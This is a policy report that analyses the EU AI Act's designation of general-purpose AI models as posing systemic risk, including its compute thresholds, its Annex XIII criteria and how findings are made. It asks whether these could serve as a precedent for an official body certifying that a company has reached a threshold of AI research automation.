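# EU designation of systemic-risk AI models as a precedent for certifying AI research automation

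## Background: the EU rules and the certification question

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on AI. Most of its rules concern AI systems and depend on what people use them for, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. A shorter set of rules covers the large models that many of those systems run on. Under these rules, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, can decide that a model poses "systemic risk", which gives the company behind it extra duties.

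AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and development with little or no human labour. Several AI companies have written down a degree of automation that would call for a response, and so far the companies themselves have mostly judged whether they have reached it. A public body could make that judgement instead, and might model its role on the EU's power to designate individual AI models as posing systemic risk.

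### Two tiers of models

The rules on models apply to general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which developers can build into many products. A familiar example is the language model inside a chatbot. The chatbot itself is an AI system and falls under a different scheme, the four levels of risk on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers based outside the EU have the same duties as those inside it, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from early 2025.

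The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out the lower-tier duties, which apply to every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must keep technical documentation that the authorities can ask to see, and give a version of it to companies that build on the model. It must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, with public parameters, is exempt from the two documentation duties.

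The upper tier is for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The European Commission's examples are a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and an autonomous model that people have trouble controlling. The Commission's *Article 51* page lists two ways into the tier. A model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Such a decision is called a designation, and its exact legal nature needs separate treatment.

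Providers in the upper tier keep all the lower-tier duties and lose the open-source exemption. *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that arise during development. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its hardware against cyberattack.

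A provider can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice that independent experts drafted with AI companies and others. A provider that doesn't follow the code must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the duties.

### Training compute and FLOP

A general-purpose model consists largely of numbers, often billions, that determine how it turns an input into an output. To train the model, a developer runs enormous quantities of data through it and adjusts those numbers a little at a time. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) this takes, each one an addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places.

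Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations per second, would need about twelve days to do that much computation. In its questions and answers, the Commission estimated that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros. For the lower tier, general-purpose models, the AI Office uses a threshold of 10^23 FLOP. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*, a law-firm briefing, a model above that threshold should count as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

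It is odd to regulate AI models by the amount of arithmetic used to train them, since the worry is about what they can do. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the usual reason for doing so. Rules based on capabilities would be more direct, but people often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, or even released it. Compute is easier to use because the developer has to set aside the chips beforehand. This also lets the Act require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. It is much less clear that AI research automation has a measure that is as easy to count.

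### The institutions

The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is part of the Commission rather than a separate agency. The January 2024 Commission decision that created it, available on EUR-Lex, placed it within one of the Commission's departments. The Act's references to the AI Office are legally references to the Commission, so the Office's decisions are the Commission's. In June 2026 Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported figures that Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen had given to a member of the European Parliament. The Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, and most of that unit had technical backgrounds.

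The AI Board consists mainly of representatives of the member states. It coordinates the national authorities and advises on how to apply the Act, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office* page. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, has a more direct role in designation because it can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning that may lead to a model's designation. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Their remit includes model classification and evaluation methods. By then, the model rules had applied for ten months without a panel to send alerts.

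### From law to enforcement

The EU adopted the Act in June 2024. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts begin to apply in stages. The dates that matter for models are these:

| Date | What changed for general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties began to apply to models placed on the market from then on |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation, (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force |
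| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gained its enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 |

So for a year providers had duties that the Commission could not enforce. The AI Office spent that year receiving information and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, describes these dialogues as the Commission's first tool of choice and says they will continue. The Commission can now also formally request information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor. Mätzler's *Takeaways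 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent model providers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), came six days before the enforcement powers took effect. It mainly postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The reasons given in its preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

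The amendments to the AI Act did not change its rules on systemic risk. None of the 43 numbered amending points in the official text on EUR-Lex alters Articles 51 to 55 or Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation. Steptoe likewise found, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, that the amending regulation neither suspends nor defers the duties for general-purpose models.

Some of the changes come close. One entitles the AI Office to adequate resources. Another gives it sole authority, with some exceptions, over AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. A third restates the Commission's existing power to update the compute threshold by delegated act. Such an act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (representing the member states' governments) objects.

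### The certification question

In its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reports that AI agents at the leading companies write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The concern is a feedback loop, in which more capable AI does more of the research that produces more capable AI. Many call this recursive self-improvement if no human has to intervene. Progress might then outrun the ability to measure what new models can do and to prepare safeguards, although the Institute also sees reasons why progress could slow down.

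An automation threshold is a stated level of AI research automation that, once reached, is meant to trigger duties or a response. Companies define this level quite differently. Amazon's threshold is the point at which AI could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of dangerous frontier models. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon tested its own model on a set of machine-learning research tasks to see how close it came. Anthropic's threshold, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) quotes it, is AI that compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

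Anthropic's record is an example of a company judging its own models. On 10 February 2026 it announced its "determination" that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but acknowledged that it was hard to rule out a crossing with confidence. Two weeks later it published a comprehensive rewrite of the policy. An outside assessment of the old policy, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), had already judged the higher of Anthropic's two research thresholds quite precisely defined, but found no explanation of how the company meant to measure it.

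Anthropic has since allowed external review. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on this, and in November 2026 the evaluation group METR published an assessment that Anthropic had commissioned. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they would previously have improved in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help competitors.

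That estimate is very close to the threshold of two years of progress in one. Whether it meets the threshold depends on whether benchmark scores are judged a fair measure of progress, whether METR's earlier years are treated as the same baseline as 2018–2024, and how to count the fifth of the speed-up that METR did not credit to AI. On one simple reading, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra year, which makes 1.8 years of progress in one and falls just short. A different reading would put Anthropic above the threshold.

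Companies have a good claim to make these choices, since they hold the evidence and understand it best, but their incentives can bias them in either direction. A company that expects costly duties has a reason to find that it is still below the threshold. A company seeking investors has a reason to exaggerate its automation, and Salvaggio pointed out that Anthropic was about to go public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

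Governments have started to ask AI companies for information. California requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their own models. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a California state agency has also recommended mandatory reporting of automation levels, on a scale that independent researchers proposed for individual research tasks. Both measures concern disclosure, and neither makes an official responsible for determining whether a company has crossed a threshold.

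Certification would be a formal finding, by a body with recognised authority, that a stated condition holds. It seems to need at least four things (this report's own list, made for this comparison and not taken from a published scheme).

- **Authority.** Some law or agreement has to make the finding count, including for a company that disputes it.
- **A test.** It should be precise enough that two competent assessors would usually reach the same answer.
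- **A procedure.** Somebody has to be able to open the inquiry, the company needs a chance to reply, and there has to be a way to revisit the result.
- **Evidence.** For AI research automation, most of it lies inside the companies, in code repositories and records of experiments that nobody outside normally sees.

The nearest published proposal deals mostly with the third. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes independent audits that end in categorical findings, with a right of appeal. A company would have to fix any failing and have the fix verified before it resumed work. The audits would check whether people still understand the automated research, not how much of it AI does. The proposal also points out that rules that apply only once a company releases a model to the public do not cover research done before release, which is a difficulty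 for any scheme modelled on the AI Act.

The discussion below follows the order of the four needs. It first covers the EU's arrangements for systemic risk, from the Commission's authority to the evidence it can demand, and then applies the same requirements to AI research automation.

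## How classification, designation and certification differ

Classification means that a model has systemic-risk status, however it acquired that status. Designation by the Commission is one way to acquire it, but a model can also have it without a Commission decision. The AI Act also provides for certificates, but these cover AI systems, not models, so calling any finding about a model "certification" needs some justification.

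### How a model comes to have the status

Article 51(1) classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. Condition (a) is that the model has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with technical tools such as benchmarks. Condition (b) is that the Commission decides the model has capabilities "or an impact equivalent" to those in (a).

Whether a model meets condition (a) depends on the model itself, and no official has to agree first. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model has the status and its provider owes the extra duties from the moment the model meets the condition. Condition (b), by contrast, can't be met until the Commission acts.

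For a model above the compute threshold, the law presumes that condition (a) holds, and the provider must notify the Commission. The provider reports its compute estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. It can attach a rebuttal arguing that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If it doesn't, the model has systemic-risk status without any further step, based only on the provider's own calculation of the model's compute.

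Condition (a) refers to capabilities and not to compute, so a model trained with half the threshold amount would meet it if it matched the best models. Read literally, Article 52(1) would then oblige the provider to notify the European Commission. The Commission's guidelines set out a narrower duty, under which providers currently have to notify only if their model crosses the compute threshold or they heavily modify somebody else's model that already has high-impact capabilities. On that reading, the small but very capable model has systemic-risk status and its provider must meet the safety duties, but nobody has to tell the Commission. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In practice, the Commission would probably settle the matter by designating the model once it heard of it.

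The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on two legal bases, both given on its *Article 52* page. Under Article 52(4), it may designate a general-purpose model using the Annex XIII criteria, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. A model below the compute threshold can get systemic-risk status this way. Under Article 52(1), the Commission may designate a model that presents systemic risk but of which it has not been notified. The guidelines treat an Article 52(1) designation as a response to a breach, for which the Commission may also fine the provider. Recital 113, one of the numbered explanations in the Act's preamble, also covers models that nobody had previously known to meet the requirements, according to the text at Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*.

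When the duties begin depends on the legal basis for designation. Suppose a model crosses the threshold in March, the provider doesn't notify the Commission, and the Commission finds out and designates the model in September. Under Article 52(1) the duties run from March, so the provider is already six months behind. If the Commission instead designates a model below the threshold under Article 52(4), the duties begin when it informs the provider. Lawyers would call the Article 52(4) decision constitutive, because it creates the status, and the Article 52(1) decision declaratory, because it records a status the model already had.

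### Four parts of a finding

"Certification" has a technical meaning in standards writing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and inspection, defines conformity assessment as a demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces the ISO/IEC definition of an attestation, which is a formal statement, based on a decision, that the requirements have been fulfilled. Gaia-X's *Certification* defines certification as attestation by a third party. A third party is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. The ISO/IEC term for a company's attestation to its own product is a declaration.

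This report divides a formal finding into four parts: who makes it, what they find, the standard of proof, and its effect. The table applies this division to a designation, a certificate under the AI Act, and a company's statement that its model has or has not crossed a threshold.

| | Designation under Article 52(4) | Certificate from a notified body | Company's own statement |
|---|---|---|---|
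| Who finds | The Commission | An independent body that a national authority has approved | The company |
| What they find | The model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities | A high-risk AI system meets the Act's requirements | The model has or has not reached a level that the company defined |
| Standard of proof | An overall assessment of the Annex XIII criteria | Assessment against written requirements | Whatever the company chooses |
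| Effect | Extra duties, with no end date | A step towards the market, for four or five years at most | Whatever the company has promised |

A notified body is an organisation that tests, inspects and certifies other people's products. In the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the Act also uses "designation" for a national authority's approval of these bodies. Designation in this sense is a permission, unlike the designation of a systemic-risk model.

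If a high-risk system needs a certificate, its provider must satisfy a notified body, which checks, among other things, the provider's quality management system against Article 17, according to the copy of Annex VII on Springlex. The European Commission's *Article 44* says the certificate lasts up to five years for AI systems that fall under the EU product laws in Annex I, and up to four for the sensitive uses in Annex III. The body can extend it only after a new assessment. If the system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider corrects the problem in time. The body must give reasons, and an appeal must be available.

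Designation is nearly the reverse of certification. It adds the duties in Article 55 and removes the open-source exemption. Providers don't apply for it, and it gives them no permission, because the Act doesn't require permission to put a model on the market. A provider can go on selling a designated model if it meets the duties.

The European Commission doesn't accept a provider's safeguards, existing or planned, as grounds for leaving a model out of the systemic-risk classification, although they do count towards the provider's duty to reduce risk. Two equally capable models therefore have the same status even if one is well protected and the other is not, whereas a certificate is meant to distinguish between them.

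Certificates and designations also differ when nobody acts. The certificate expires, while the designation continues until the provider gets it reassessed, which it can first request after six months. Continuing seems the right default for a finding about danger. But a finding can go out of date even if the model hasn't changed, because the European Commission treats high-impact capabilities as whatever the most advanced models can do at the time. A finding that AI had compressed two years of progress, measured at a stated past pace, into one year wouldn't go out of date in this way.

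### What a designation establishes

The Commission can conclude that a model presents systemic risk without naming the capability that worries it. Recital 111, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Article 51 Classification of General-Purpose AI Models*, calls for "an overall assessment" of the Annex XIII criteria, which include the size of the training data and the number of users. EU law does require the Commission to give the provider reasons. The public may learn much less, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish only a list of models with systemic risk, and to protect trade secrets when it does.

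The Act doesn't state how sure the European Commission has to be. For a model above the compute threshold, the provider has to bring the evidence against the presumption, and the Commission looks for arguments "manifestly calling into question" it. Quinn Emanuel's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note for providers, describes the Commission's discretion over such arguments as broad. For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to make the case itself, so the burden of proof differs although the resulting status is identical.

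A designation is strongest in its legal effect. A Commission decision binds the company to which it is addressed, and a provider that ignores the resulting duties risks a fine. An expert opinion has no such effect, however good it is, and a qualified alert alone creates no duties for the provider. According to the Gaia-X definition, an attestation provides no legal guarantee of itself, so an ordinary certificate has legal effect only if a law or a contract gives it one. If METR concluded that a company had automated most of its research, the AI Act would attach no duties to that finding, even if it rested on better evidence than any designation does.

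The status also carries over when a model is changed. If another company modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, the European Commission will normally regard that company as the provider of a new model and presume that the new model also has high-impact capabilities. If the original provider keeps developing the model, the Commission treats each later version as the same model.

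The AI Act's systemic-risk classification and designation apply to models. The degree of AI research automation is a property of a company's research process, which may involve several models, a lot of other software and some people. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows for assessing processes and organisations as well as products, so a certificate could cover a research process, which a designation under the AI Act could not.

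### What a company's own statement establishes

Anthropic's announcement about Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 was a declaration in the ISO/IEC sense. Anthropic itself had defined the threshold, chosen the evidence, and decided how much doubt to tolerate. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (2026) points out that this is a general problem with safety claims. Companies decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions.

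Hiring an outside assessor can help, but ISO/IEC still counts the work as the company's own if the assessor acts on the company's behalf and under its control. The status of METR's review of Anthropic therefore depends mainly on who controlled the work. Anthropic commissioned the review, but that doesn't establish who controlled it. Anthropic's redactions limited what readers could check, but that is different from controlling what METR concluded.

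A company's statement about its own model can have legal force. A notification under Article 52(1) is one such statement, and it can be enough to show that the full set of duties applies, because the law attaches consequences to the fact the company reports. A law could do the same with a company's report that it had crossed an automation threshold, but the AI Office can check a FLOP count much more easily than it could check whether people or AI did the research.

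### Three awkward cases

If a provider notifies the Commission of a model, offers no rebuttal and complies, the model has the same systemic-risk status as any other, even if the Commission never designates it. It belongs on the published list, which covers all models with systemic risk, but no public body has made a finding about it. A provider that contests the status and loses gets a more official result, because the Commission must then issue a reasoned decision confirming it. An entry on the list therefore doesn't necessarily reflect an official finding.

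The Commission could designate a small, cheap model for its reach, even one well below the compute threshold and far behind the best models, if it were built into office software all over Europe. Under Annex XIII, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the Commission presumes a high impact on the internal market once a provider has made a model available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for an impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, and recital 111 likewise treats reach as an alternative to those capabilities.

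The provider could reasonably object that a model without high-impact capabilities can't pose systemic risk, because Article 3(65) defines that risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The European Commission relies on this definition when it accepts that a provider can disprove systemic risk by disproving high-impact capabilities. But the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) would be redundant if high-impact capabilities were always necessary. This second argument seems slightly stronger, because courts are reluctant to treat words in a law as having no effect, but it isn't obviously right. If it is right, designation sometimes shows only that a model is popular, so we can't safely infer that a designated model is among the most capable.

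The European Commission can designate only general-purpose models as posing systemic risk. It therefore can't designate a specialist model that handles only protein or DNA sequences, even if evaluators find that the model gives real help with making a biological weapon. The Commission's guidelines don't count a model as general-purpose if it is competent only at a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or modelling the weather, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

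If the model is general-purpose, the Commission can designate it. Annex XIII lists biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider, and one domain could weigh heavily in an overall assessment. It is less clear whether the model would meet condition (a) without a Commission decision, because the definition of high-impact capabilities leaves open whether a model must match the most advanced ones in every respect or only in some.

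There is no separate status for biology. The provider takes on the general duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, and someone who sees only the list of systemic-risk models can't tell what the Commission was worried about.

A model that is exceptional only at AI research looks like a plausible candidate for designation. Recital 110, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, includes "training other models" among the risks that deserve attention, and the European Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But the list of systemic-risk models need not distinguish such a model from an office assistant with 10,000 business customers.

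### How far the word "certification" fits

ISO/IEC classes regulators that apply product laws to protect consumers and the public as second parties, because they represent users' interests. According to the Gaia-X definition, there is no term for an attestation by a second party. A finding by the Commission therefore falls into the one category that has no name in the standards vocabulary. This is not a serious problem, because the vocabulary developed around manufactured goods, and people mainly want a third party to be independent of the company being assessed, which the Commission is.

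In the looser sense of any formal finding by a recognised authority, certification covers only some parts of the EU scheme. Classification by presumption is not certification, because no authority makes a finding. An Article 52(4) designation is made by a suitable authority and is binding, but the condition for designation is vague.

The closest precedent for certifying AI research automation is designation under Article 52(1) for failure to notify. In such a case, the Commission would usually find that a particular model had met a condition set in advance by law and that the provider should have reported it. If a law replaced the compute threshold with an automation threshold, a public body certifying that a company had crossed it would be doing roughly the same thing.

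The Commission's acceptance of a rebuttal resembles a certificate in the ordinary, favourable sense. The provider requests it and benefits from it, but must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, and can lose the exemption.

The choice of word also matters for a practical reason. Companies usually show certificates to customers, and a company courting investors might be glad to advertise an official certificate that AI does 95% of its research. "Designation" sounds less like an award, though a company could still advertise one. It matters more which features a public body takes from each process. Its finding would need to be binding, like a designation, because the company may well disagree with it. The body would also need written requirements, like those for a certificate, because otherwise nobody could tell from the finding how much of the research AI was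 doing.

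## The tests: training compute and the Annex XIII criteria

The main test for classifying a model as a systemic risk without a Commission decision is training compute, which a provider can calculate from its own records. To designate a model under Article 52(4), the Commission weighs the seven criteria in Annex XIII. Training compute is a clear number, but it measures only what went into a model. The Annex XIII criteria are closer to what people fear from advanced AI, though only one of them includes a figure.

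### What counts as training compute

Language models usually go through several stages of training. In pre-training, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Fine-tuning comes later and uses a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts it to favour the attempts that score well. Many developers also train on synthetic data, which is material generated by an AI model.

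Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and recital 111 gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines add a general rule that a provider should count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. That includes any compute that directly updates the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Reinforcement learning therefore counts, although it isn't listed in the annex on counting.

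The Commission uses a narrower count for the lower tier, which tests whether a model passes 10^23 FLOP and is probably general-purpose. Here the provider counts only the compute that directly updates parameters, so the same model can have a different correct total for each tier.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
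| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose parameters the provider merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Safety tests and other diagnostics | No |
| Experiments that help only by teaching people something | No |
| Training a "parent" model that this model learns to imitate | No |
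| Training helper models, such as those that score attempts in reinforcement learning | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Under the Commission's rule on discarded samples, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used for all 100, because it couldn't have found those ten otherwise. A data-generation experiment that fails altogether doesn't count. *Measuring Training Compute*, from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, recommends leaving out discarded versions or branches of a model. The Commission doesn't mention abandoned branches, but its rule probably excludes most of them too, since they usually help the final model only through what the staff learn.

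The largest gap in the compute count is distillation, which means training one model to imitate another, called the parent. Suppose a company uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then 2×10^24 FLOP to train a small one on the large model's answers. The small model may be nearly as good at many tasks, but the parent's training doesn't count towards its total. Counting all such training would put almost every small model from a large developer above the threshold, so the Commission had a reason to limit what counts.

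The exclusion for experiments is more relevant to AI research automation. It covers compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as compute used for research that leads to a more efficient training technique. If AI agents used 3×10^24 FLOP on experiments, found a better technique and built it into the next model without anyone on the staff studying the results, the exclusion, read literally, wouldn't apply. The provider would then count the experiments under the general rule. Two companies could therefore run identical experiments and report different totals, depending on whether people or AI learned from them. The Commission probably didn't intend this, and it says the list of exclusions may change as technology evolves.

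A company that modifies another company's model may also have to calculate whether it has used more than a third of the original training compute. If it can't find or estimate the original figure, and the original model has systemic-risk status, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3×10^24. The limit is relative because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model, so a single figure for all models would have caught light changes to large models and missed heavy changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently exceed the limit.

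Any list like this gives companies a reason to move work from counted rows to uncounted ones. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn that each definition encourages designs that comply technically while avoiding the spirit of the rule. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, and it doesn't represent the Commission's position. Their proposal resembled the rule the Commission adopted, with a broad default and specific exclusions.

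### Two worked estimates

Providers may choose any method of estimating compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The Commission describes two. The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N), the time they run in seconds (L), each chip's theoretical peak speed (H) and the average share of that speed they actually reach (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Take a training run on 10,000 chips that lasts 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds. The Commission puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at 9.89×10^14 operations per second. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of this:

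C = 10,000 × 2,592,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.40 ≈ 1.03×10^25 FLOP

The model is just above the threshold, but at 39% utilisation the total would be 9.998×10^24 FLOP, just below it. Both totals round to 1.0×10^25 at the two significant figures the Commission wants providers to report. Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to know in advance. The Commission assumes 50% in its own examples, and at that rate the same chips would cross the threshold after a little over 23 days. A provider that estimates 9×10^24 in good faith could have used almost 1.2×10^25 and still be within the permitted error.

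The architecture-based method starts from the model's design. In a forward pass the model makes a prediction, and in a backward pass the software works out how to adjust each parameter. For many large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, a token being a word or part of a word. The 6 is the sum of roughly two operations per parameter per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

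A hypothetical developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6×10^24 FLOP. Generating the synthetic tokens in that data took another 3×10^24, and reinforcement learning takes 2×10^24. The total is 1.1×10^25, so the model is above the threshold, although no single stage exceeds it.

This case depends on the details of the counting rules. A model of the same size would have needed only forward passes to write the synthetic data, so 3×10^24 FLOP would have produced about 15 trillion tokens. If the developer kept a tenth of them, counting only that tenth would bring the total down to 8.3×10^24, so the rule on discarded samples matters. Publishing the synthetic data would bring the total down to 8×10^24, because compute used to generate publicly accessible data doesn't count. The Commission excludes this compute because it may be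 impossible to distinguish such data from other public text. Few companies would give their rivals an expensive data set just to avoid the threshold, but they could.

The two methods can also check each other. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring both and investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. But an honest developer with better methods than its competitors would look the same as one that underreported its compute.

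### Why compute can be known before training ends

A developer can estimate most inputs to the hardware formula before a run begins. It has to reserve the chips and schedule their time, the manufacturer publishes their peak speed, and earlier runs indicate likely utilisation. Recital 112 likewise states that training takes considerable planning, including the allocation of compute in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

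The Commission therefore expects a provider to estimate the model's cumulative compute before the large pre-training run. If the estimate is above the threshold, the duty to notify begins then, before there is a finished model to test. If it is below, the provider has to keep tracking actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. Erben and colleagues thought developers would typically be sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts, but noted that this early information has limited value for assessing risk.

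Early estimates are most reliable when pre-training makes up most of the total, but its share is shrinking. In the invented case above, pre-training uses only 6×10^24 FLOP. If the developer hadn't yet decided on the synthetic data or the amount of reinforcement learning, it could honestly predict a total well below 10^25 and cross the threshold months later. Erben and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that used about 20% of its compute after pre-training, as a sign of this shift.

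The same applies after release, because the Commission counts a provider's later improvements as work on the same model. A model that starts at 8×10^24 FLOP can therefore cross the threshold a year later, even if no single update is large.

### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The Commission must take all seven Annex XIII criteria into account when it considers designating a model under Article 52(4), according to the text in Prighter's *Annex XIII*. The list has no weights and no minimum number of criteria that a model must satisfy.

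Criterion (a) is the number of parameters, and criterion (b) is the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens. Criterion (c) is training compute again, but it allows substitutes such as the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. These could help if a provider's own compute count is missing or hard to believe.

These first three criteria overlap a lot. By the approximation above, multiplying (a) by the data set size in (b) and then by six gives a figure close to (c). A model with little training compute will usually have few parameters, a small data set or both, though there are exceptions, including models that use only some of their many parameters for each token. Data quality is a separate matter and could make a small model surprisingly good. Still, when the Commission designates a model below the threshold, it will normally do so because of the other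 four criteria.

Criterion (d) covers a model's modalities, the types of input and output it handles, such as text, images or video, as well as specific types of data, such as biological sequences. It includes the state-of-the-art threshold for high-impact capabilities in each modality, which suggests that the Commission should compare a video model with other video models rather than with the best chatbots. A general-purpose model that is unremarkable at most things could therefore count as leading in one modality.

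Criterion (e) comes closest to asking what a model can do. It covers benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and other evaluations, and lists several things to consider:

- how many tasks the model can do without additional training
- how readily it picks up unfamiliar kinds of task
- how autonomous and scalable it is
- which tools it can use

Annex XIII doesn't name any benchmark or set a passing score. The tools it mentions are things a model can use to get work done, such as a web browser or a program for running code.

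In its answers to common questions about the Act, the European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" for designation. The answer concerns AI agents, which carry out actions as well as produce text, and the Commission describes its thinking on them as preliminary. "Decisive" could mean that high autonomy is sufficient on its own, or that it can settle cases that the other criteria leave open. The second reading fits better with recital 111, which calls for an overall assessment. On either reading, there would be a strong case for designating a model that could run a research project unaided for a week.

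That makes (e) the natural place in the existing tests for concerns about AI research automation. But (e) covers what a model can do. A model might score very highly while its developer's staff still do most of the research, and measuring the share done by AI is a separate problem.

Criterion (f) is reach, and it contains the only figure in the list. The Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is not a presumption of systemic risk, so the Commission would still have to consider the other criteria. Counting registered users works well for a model that companies reach through an account with the provider, but badly for one that anyone can download, because many businesses might run it without registering.

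Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users. It sets no threshold and, unlike (f), is not restricted to users in the EU. If a model had 100 million users outside Europe and few in Europe, the users outside Europe would presumably count, although the Act defines systemic risk by effects on the EU market.

The Commission would also have to decide what to compare the model with. Article 51(1)(b) requires capabilities or impact equivalent to high-impact capabilities, which means matching the most advanced models. In the preamble, as quoted on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the model must instead be equivalent to those "captured by the set threshold". By 2026 that would be much easier to meet, since a model can be trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and still be far from the best. An article takes precedence over a recital, so the stricter comparison is probably the right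 one, but the Commission could cite the recital if it wanted to designate a mid-ranking model.

### A fixed number and a moving definition

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with "the most advanced models", so the level that qualifies rises as models improve, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until somebody changes it.

A hypothetical example shows how the two diverge. Suppose the largest training run in some year uses 2×10^25 FLOP, and the largest run then grows fourfold each year, close to the rate Erben and colleagues report for notable models between 2018 and 2024. Each year, better methods also halve the compute needed to reach any given level of ability. Two years later, the largest run uses 3.2×10^26 FLOP.

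A new model trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP at that point would perform like a model trained with 4×10^25 FLOP two years earlier, because better methods make its compute four times as effective. It would beat the best model of that time, but it would have used only one thirty-second of the current leader's compute and would be far behind the most advanced models.

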